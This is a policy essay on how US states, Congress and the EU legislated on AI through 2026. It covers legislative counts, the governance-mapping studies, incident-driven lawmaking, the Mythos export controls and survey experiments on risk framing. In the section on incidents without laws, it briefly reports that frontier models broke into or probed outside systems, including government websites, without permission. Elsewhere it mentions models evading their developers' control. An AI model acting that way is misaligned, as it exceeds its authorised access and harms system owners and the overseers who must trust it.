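The states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without one were still in session.

The table below compares these figures with those for 2025. The 2025 figures for deepfakes and health insurers come from MultiState's lists, and most of the others come from Brennen.

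| Subject | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | No separate count |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| AI in health insurers' decisions | At least 3 | At least 6 |
| Frontier models | 2 | None signed; Illinois's bill had passed |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination | 0 | Colorado cut back its 2024 law |
| Data centres | 37 | 28 |

Those 14 laws came from more than 100 companion-chatbot bills. At most 14% passed, close to the 12% for all AI bills in 2025, so chatbot bills were more numerous than others but not obviously easier to pass. The comparison slightly understates their success, because several bills in one state may compete to become a single law. The laws spread quickly across states. California and New York, both Democratic-controlled, had acted in 2025, and six Democratic-controlled and eight Republican-controlled states followed within six months.

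Even this count depends on a definition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists only 12 states, although it was written two months after Brennen's count. Brennen's 14 includes "similar laws", which may explain the difference. Of the 12 laws, only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in effect by September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027.

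Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, but Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) reports new duties on employers to audit their tools and show that they do not discriminate. Both can be right, since a state can drop a general statute and still regulate hiring. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that after governors vetoed or derailed wide-ranging bills, legislators returned with narrower ones. Epstein Becker Green also names health care as the most active subject of 2026, while Brennen names companion chatbots. But the law firm tracks only consumer transparency, health care and employment, so it has no separate category for chatbots, deepfakes or frontier models that could rank first.

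Data-centre laws address a harm that neither of the two main framings emphasizes. Until 2025, state legislation on data centres did little except grant tax incentives. Several of the 2026 laws protect other electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centres. Idaho limited where the centres can buy cooling water, and Washington removed a tax exemption for their replacement equipment. Adding the 28 data-centre laws to the 109 gives a larger total, but that total then includes utility pricing.

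The July figures are a minimum for the year. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 that month, and by October three states had frontier laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). In late October New York added stricter limits on how companion chatbots may behave with children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A technology trade association published its own review of the year on 1 December, but Jones's summary of it gives no total (*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026). These additions all concern subjects that were already active in July, so they raise the total without changing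 the pattern much.

### Congress and the defence bills

Congress has enacted more on AI than its reputation suggests, but mostly in defence legislation. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 enacted documents from January 2020 to March 2025, each either a whole law or one AI-related part of a longer law. It uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of the 147 documents, 111 (76%) came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that authorize military spending, and 36 came from ordinary legislation.

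That percentage depends heavily on whether one counts records or statutes. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the archive's staff divide each defence act into separate records by subject. Since Congress passes one such act a year, the 111 defence records come from about five statutes, while the other 36 records come from 19. Defence acts therefore account for three-quarters of the records but only about a fifth of the statutes. Not every provision treats AI as a danger. One ordered a pilot programme on the logistics of aerial refuelling, and another allowed grants for teaching AI, among other subjects, to students in a military training programme.

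The archive separates risks, which are features that make a system more or less dangerous, from harms, which are the consequences. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that about twice as many of the 147 documents address risks as address harms. The most common risk is security, followed by reliability and safety, and more than half of the security documents concern cybersecurity. The most common harms are damage to health or safety, violations of rights or liberties, and damage to infrastructure. Even the documents on rights often concern the military. One, for example, orders the Defense Department to study the online exploitation of service members' personal information.

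Very few of the provisions place concrete requirements on AI systems. Most order studies and evaluations, fund research, or convene officials and companies. Some address dangers that the catastrophic-risk camp worries about. One, for example, requires a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, but the review doesn't require anything of model developers.

The observatory's counts fit three explanations. Congress may define AI risk as a matter of national security. Another possibility is that members write AI proposals as defence provisions because Congress passes the defence act every year with many unrelated provisions attached. That would be subsystem shopping, and the definition of the risk would follow from the venue. A third possibility is that the armed forces buy a lot of AI, so the committees that oversee them have more of it to legislate about. The counts also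 stop two months before President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does bind private companies.

### A language model grades 1,000 documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* is a larger project that uses the same archive. It covers more than 1,000 AGORA documents, as they stood on 23 March 2026. The researchers, working with CSET, had a language model grade how well each document covers each risk in MIT's classification. In the pilot, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, a small test for a tool that then graded over 950. They later replaced a five-point scale with three grades ("no coverage", "minimal coverage" and "good coverage"). The shorter scale was more reliable, according to a summary of the 2026 update, also called *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

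The five risks that the most documents cover are security vulnerabilities and attacks, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest cover are the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, economic and cultural devaluation, centralization of power, and environmental harm. On this evidence, neither framing dominates. Concerns about privacy and transparency usually come from the present-harm side, while security could belong to either. The documents also tend to refer to "AI systems" in general and seldom single out frontier models.

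The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports several biases. Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, so the map does not represent the world. The model also tends to find coverage where there is none when a document uses general governance language. This problem is worst for "governance failure", second on the list above. The researchers warned that in an earlier version, the *AI Governance Map*, the model interpreted this category too poorly for anyone to rely on the result. They were still validating the method in 2026 and describe the grades as broad patterns rather than precise measurements.

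The documents' legislative status is a bigger difficulty for comparing enacted laws. Most are binding in form, but only 44% of these are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. A risk can therefore look well covered because many failed bills addressed it. The map is also not independent confirmation of the observatory's finding that security comes first, because both include the same defence provisions. Its low ranking for environmental harm reflects a mainly federal archive, at a time when states were passing 28 data-centre laws in six months.

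### One author's scores for 21 instruments

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure how strongly instruments cover risks as well as whether they cover them. Franklin chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, voluntary standards, international declarations and the safety policies of AI companies, and scored each from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if these were backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. The mean of the 609 scores was 0.64.

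Franklin then grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and category. The instrument did not address the category in 58% of these combinations, only mentioned it in 30%, had substantive provisions on it in 10%, and had provisions with enforcement in 2%, or about three combinations. Alignment and control had the highest mean score, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

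The scores are Franklin's own judgements. Franklin published them with the supporting excerpts and invited corrections, but no second scorer checked them, whereas AGORA's annotators check each other's work. The results also depend on which instruments were included. No regulator enforces company policies or declarations, so a sample made up mostly of them will show little enforcement whatever legislatures do. Averaging across all 29 risks also gives narrow laws low scores. A deepfake statute with strong penalties would score 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28, for a mean of 0.10, which is lower than the mean for a vague declaration that mentioned every risk once. Franklin's figures are therefore better evidence that broad instruments contain few enforceable provisions than that governments leave most harms unregulated.

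### Number, breadth, bindingness and enforcement

A count of laws measures how often legislatures acted on a subject, but not how many systems, people and harms each law reaches, whether it requires anything and of whom, or whether anyone enforces it. The frontier laws and the deepfake laws differ on all three.

The number of laws needed to cover a harm nationwide depends on who causes it, so 67 deepfake laws in one year do not necessarily show a much larger commitment than two frontier laws. Many of the 67 forbid much the same conduct in different states, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now forbids part of it everywhere. Each state law still gives local prosecutors or victims a remedy they may have lacked, but the tenth such law adds less to the range of harms covered than the first. Frontier developers are few and sell nationally, so a single state can change how all of them document and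 report risks. A second state's law adds little unless it imposes a new duty, as Illinois did with yearly audits.

The most numerous laws can still be the most binding for the people they cover. An individual who publishes a deepfake may face prison, while a large frontier developer that violates SB 53 faces only a civil penalty that is small relative to its revenue. However, the developer has to plan, publish and report continuously, while the individual only has to avoid publishing deepfakes.

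Counts of AI laws also leave out older general laws. AGORA, for example, excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes later rules that apply it to AI. Some discrimination by hiring tools was already illegal before any legislature passed an AI statute, but no earlier law required developers to report that a model had evaded their control. Low counts of discrimination laws therefore make job applicants look less protected than they are, though they don't exaggerate how far legislators have turned away from the subject.

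Enforcement is the hardest of these to measure. MultiState and Brennen count enactments, not investigations, fines or lawsuits, and most companion-chatbot laws are too new to have produced any. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* proposes measures such as how quickly regulators investigate, how often they act and whether they have enough staff. With these figures, researchers could distinguish deepfake laws that prosecutors use regularly from those they ignore.

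## How incidents and warnings open policy windows

Deepfake and companion-chatbot laws have spread through the states faster than laws on other AI harms, and both followed cases with named victims. In Kingdon's terms, such cases feed the problem stream because they show who was hurt and offer an account of who hurt them. Supporters can then propose an already drafted bill as the remedy and pass it when the political calendar gives them a chance, for example when an ally takes over a committee or a larger bill has to pass by a deadline.

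People worried about catastrophic risk want legislators to act before anyone dies, so they rely on expert warnings, demonstrations of what a model can do, and near misses instead of victims' testimony. Opponents can dispute this evidence more easily. President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Demonstrations often come from the company that sells the model, so people may suspect its motives.

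Some present harms also lack visible victims. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects may never learn that software was involved, so has no story to tell a legislator. Whether people can tell that they were harmed, and by whom, may therefore predict legislation better than whether the harm is present or future.

### From a Texas high school to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 2 October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, woke to frantic messages from a friend. A fellow student had used AI to turn ordinary photos of Berry and other girls into nude images, and within a day altered photos of nine girls were going around the school (*A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes*, The Texas Tribune, 2025). That month, 15-year-old Francesca Mani of New Jersey learned that classmates had done the same to her. Both girls met silence or indifference from platforms and school boards, according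 to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025).

Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting politicians in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024. Cruz's staff drafted a bill, and both girls testified at a hearing in Texas that June. In December 2024 lawmakers put the bill into a spending deal, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged Congress to reject it. Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May, 595 days after Berry saw the messages. Platforms then had another year to set up a removal process.

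Between the bill's failure in December and its passage in the spring, the politics changed but the facts of the incident did not, so the incident alone cannot explain the different outcome. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the biggest challenge was securing floor time, and that the bill moved quickly in the House because of Melania Trump's support. The bill's remedy also made it easier to pass. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said that technology companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post.

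Officials credited the victims. Cruz called Berry "the impetus for this bill", and Melania Trump said at the signing that Berry and others like her had made it a national priority. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* thanks four advocates by name. McAdams contacted Cruz's office before the bill existed, which supports his account of its origin, although sponsors have an obvious reason to praise victims at a signing ceremony.

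The DEFIANCE Act, a rival bill led by Democrats Dick Durbin and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, offers a rough comparison. It would let victims sue the people who make such images. Chow writes that during Biden's presidency it seemed more likely to pass than any other deepfake bill. The Senate passed it in 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes*. Both bills addressed the same harm and could draw on the same kind of victim, so differences in their sponsors, remedies and timing better explain why only one became law.

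### Grok's undressing images

Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X found they could get its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children, by replying to a post with a request. The Senate again passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January, unanimously and amid what Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) calls "widening uproar" over the images. Senators could act within weeks because Durbin had reintroduced the bill the previous May. The House did not act as quickly, and wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, lists "Held at the desk" as the latest action.

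European lawmakers added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make nude images of real people, to a bill already in progress. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, without including such a ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted a similar one, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May that Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links to the Grok scandal. They signed the regulation on 8 July, 176 days after the Senate's vote, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

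The omnibus had its own deadline because it postponed duties on high-risk systems that would otherwise have started in early August. The EU published it with nine days to spare, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* notes. A new protection against deepfakes became law through a bill meant to lighten the AI Act, when negotiators could not easily let that bill fail.

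The Texas and Grok cases also pointed to different culprits. In Aledo, a student made the images and Snapchat left the accounts up for months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act accordingly puts its duties on publishers and platforms. The Grok scandal drew attention to the tool. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the EU ban covers both companies that market such tools without adequate safeguards and people who use them to make the images. This fits Stone's argument that duties fall on whoever is blamed. The Senate's response fits it less well, because senators passed a bill that had already been drafted. It lets victims sue individuals but, as Engadget points out, would not stop Grok from generating the images.

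Other governments responded without passing new laws. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X under the existing Online Safety Act, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

### Teenagers' deaths and the chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. Few people outside the family knew of the chatbot's role until October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She alleged that it had caused his death by designing a dangerous product and offering it to children. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, just under a year after the lawsuit.

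In August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Padilla had already introduced the bill, so the lawsuit did not prompt it, but it may have helped the bill through its final votes. When Newsom signed it, he referred to young people whom unregulated technology had harmed. The deaths made some law likely but did not determine which one, and on the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

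Newsom signed another chatbot law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. As Lau and colleagues summarise it, the law requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits of child safety. Legislators had removed independent audits from SB 243 a year earlier. New cases may explain why the audits passed this time. So may the chatbot laws that other states had passed in the meantime, which made California's rules look less unusual. Those states could cite the same few deaths and borrow from California's text, which would help explain why the laws spread so quickly.

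### Claude Mythos and the voluntary framework

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The announcement demonstrated the model's capabilities and did not involve any victims.

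On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks, most of whom were already in Washington for other meetings. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the aim was to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, which helps explain why they reacted so quickly.

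The administration then disagreed about whether the bigger problem was the danger of the models or the risk of slowing their developers down. Hassett suggested on television that companies might release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Encode recorded. On 21 May, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony for an order on the subject about three hbefore it was due to begin. Trump said that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

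Trump signed an order on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives "new national security considerations" as a reason and names neither Mythos nor any incident. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed had a 90-day period. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

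The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies will see the details.

Mythos was probably the main cause of the order's timing. The Week's *AI* lists it first among three changes behind the White House's new interest in oversight. Mythos explains less about the order's content, since the framework largely extended an existing arrangement. Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order was unlikely to change much in practice.

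The government's most forceful response came outside the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, which removed both from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither step relied on a new act of Congress. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after this no developer could treat the framework as truly voluntary. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump, but OpenAI itself said it had limited the launch because officials asked.

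Secrecy may help explain why Mythos produced executive action but no statute. The families of the deepfake victims could hold press conferences, but Anthropic had to withhold details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would have helped attackers, and it briefed officials in private. Agencies that can classify evidence are better placed to act on this kind of danger than legislators who need public support for a vote.

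| Event | Response | Lag in days | New legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photos in Aledo, 2 October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed, 19 May 2025 | 595 | Do not publish; platforms remove images on request |
| Sewell Setzer's death, 28 February 2024 | SB 243 signed, 13 October 2025 | 593 | Crisis protocol and disclosure |
| Adam Raine's death, 11 April 2025 | SB 1119 signed, 10 September 2026 | 517 | Parental controls and outside audits |
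| Grok images, counted from 13 January 2026 | EU ban signed, 8 July 2026 | 176 | Do not market nudifier tools without safeguards |
| Mythos announcement, 7 April 2026 | Export controls, 12 June 2026 | 66 | Restrictions on two models from one company |
| Mythos announcement, 7 April 2026 | Voluntary framework complete, 3 August 2026 | 118 | None |

A president can sign an order without waiting for a legislature, so the lags do not show that governments take catastrophic risk more seriously. The victims waited longer, but the resulting laws impose duties that courts and regulators can enforce.

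### Few scandals in federal strategy, 2016 to 2020

Before ChatGPT, federal AI strategy documents rarely mentioned incidents that harmed people. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US government had published on its AI website as key to its strategy. Schiff recorded each mention of a focusing event or of an indicator, meaning a measure that signals a problem. "Traditional" events included technical advances, victories in games, military rivalry and experts' expressions of concern. "Transformative" events, which raise social and ethical issues, were protests, scandals and disasters.

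Forty of the 63 documents mentioned traditional events, and only ten mentioned transformative ones. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were traditional, as were 84% of the indicators. Yet 57 documents discussed ethics somewhere. Agencies acknowledged ethical concerns in general terms but rarely connected them to people AI had harmed. They almost never mentioned well-known cases of wrongful arrest, biased facial recognition or sexist hiring algorithms.

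Schiff classed experts' warnings as traditional, but found that warnings of catastrophic risk from prominent figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. The 96% therefore mostly reflects attention to economic growth and international competition rather than to either of the two main framings.

The study is a limited test of focusing events. Schiff coded the documents alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Schiff also defined events more broadly than usual, since the standard definition covers only those that are sudden, uncommon and typically harmful. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, whose agencies may be less inclined than legislators to discuss scandals. Schiff acknowledges that incidents may have influenced the public or members of Congress without appearing in these texts. That is plausible, since families took their stories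 to legislators in the cases of both the deepfake and chatbot laws.

### The window that opened in 2022

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave organisations worried about frontier AI an audience before most of the harms they feared had appeared. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that they used this opening too early. To justify strict rules on future models, advocates had to describe vivid dangers. Some officials came to believe that AI-assisted biological attacks were more imminent than the evidence supported, and advocates lost credibility when later tests suggested that the current risk was limited. Regulating future harms also creates burdens immediately, while its benefits are invisible even if it works.

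By late 2024, Leicht could point out that California's SB 1047 had been vetoed, Biden's executive order was vulnerable and an opposition had newly organised. The EU had passed the AI Act, which lawmakers extended to general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but doing so had used up a lot of political capital. Leicht considered Britain, whose government had made safety commitments in 2023, an exception. Leicht thought advocates should have focused on building expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which attract less opposition than regulation and can advise governments when the next policy window opens.

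Later events partly support this argument. Trump revoked Biden's order, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, survived and already had testing agreements when Mythos arrived. A concrete demonstration also moved an administration that earlier warnings had not persuaded.

The state frontier laws count against Leicht's case for waiting. They follow SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, so the early campaign produced usable drafts as well as opponents. The case also assumes, as Leicht concedes, that AI will become dangerous gradually enough to give some warning. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, legislators who waited for an incident will be too late to prevent it.

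### Incidents without laws, and laws without incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had accessed American and Australian government websites, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Although the problem was known and Congress had proposals to address it, the politics favoured self-regulation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and on 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies instead signed an accord that commits the companies to internal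 controls and external auditors.

Other laws have passed without a sudden event. California and New York adopted their frontier laws before any AI model had killed 50 people. Congress passes its annual defence acts whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the data-centre laws respond to costs that have grown gradually. Newsom signed seven more data-centre laws on 21 September 2026. Nine days later he signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Labour groups backed that bill, and organised groups can keep legislators' attention on an issue without a scandal.

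Most of these cases fit Kingdon's theory, in which indicators, deadlines and elections can also open windows. That flexibility is a weakness, because analysts can nearly always find one of the three streams to explain a result afterwards. Forecasts test the theory more strictly. Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that there would be attempts and blockades before the midterm elections of November 2026 and a brief window immediately after them.

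The first part has proved broadly right, and the second is now being tested. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

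## What framing does to public opinion and legislators

Elliston Berry's story and the Mythos announcement each came before new rules, but the timing alone cannot establish whether either changed anyone's mind. Researchers have tested framing more directly by giving people different accounts of AI risk and measuring their responses. Much of this work concerns the distraction hypothesis, the accusation that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

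Reading about extinction could distract from harms such as discrimination and deepfakes at three levels. Individuals might worry less about these harms. Newspapers, legislatures and agencies might give them less time. Or the law might protect people from them less well. Survey experiments test only what individuals believe. A committee with time for one hearing could spend it on frontier models even if every voter remained as worried about deepfakes as before.

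### The accusation and a philosophical reply

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the strongest version of the accusation. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. In 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead defend themselves by pointing to an enormous future danger, which makes present harms look small and lets them claim that only the makers of AI know how to control it.

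In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. The timing suited them, because politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated an open letter's warning about extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message worked than that they planned it together.

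Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the industry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that policy should rest on relevant research, and that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with heavy industry funding. If so, a debate about future capabilities favours the companies, which own the models. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

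*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the accusation that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms as a formal argument. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for future systems. The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

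They find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, but usually played down the risks. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047. They reject the second premise because attention is not always a fixed quantity, although they concede some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing about existential risk.

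This reply shows only that the critics have not established cause and effect, not that no distraction occurs. Nobody knows what Newsom would have signed if the extinction debate had never happened. As evidence that interest in present harms has held up, the philosophers rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms* (2023), which points to Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. Both could hold steady while present harms received a shrinking share of all attention to AI. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

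Kayser-Bril's history also has gaps. It says that before 2023, policymakers understood AI risk as proven harms. But Schiff found few mentions of such harms in federal strategy documents of that period, so there was little federal attention to divert from them. Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after the speech. But the Commission did not formally propose simplifying the Act until November 2025, and by then EU lawmakers had added duties for the most capable models.

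### What 10,800 people believed after reading headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on individuals in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant either saw no headlines or read five, with their opening lines, on one theme: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in theme but not in style.

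Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| Belief | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
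|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential disaster. Only one figure in the other three rows is negative, as they all would be if the headlines had also crowded out present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The effect disappeared in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead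 of one picked at random. Participants in June considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence that a warning about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate both dangers highly, while an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. The participants also came from a paid online panel and read five headlines once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

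### Which harms people say they would act on

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose between messages. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A theme scores above zero if people picked its messages as the most compelling more often than as the least.

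Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent results from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

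Messages about weapons and extinction both belong to the catastrophic-risk framing, but respondents reacted to them differently. Trump voters and the oldest respondents reacted most strongly to the weapons messages. SB 53 and its successors do not require a threat to humanity's survival, so a sponsor can defend them without using the extinction message, which was the least popular.

The method ranks messages against each other without a control group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether even the best message would move anyone. People are also poor judges of what they would do. Wording affected the scores too. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State,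 and they want the public to demand AI regulation. But they say warnings of mortal danger first moved people in their own field to act, so they would have been more inclined to find a different result.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger, preregistered trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation promised results that campaigners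 could use immediately.

The message about extinction came last in both countries. The message about jobs led in the American test and came well behind the one about the environment in the British test, but the American test didn't include an environmental message. The environmental result is at least consistent with the spread of data-centre laws.

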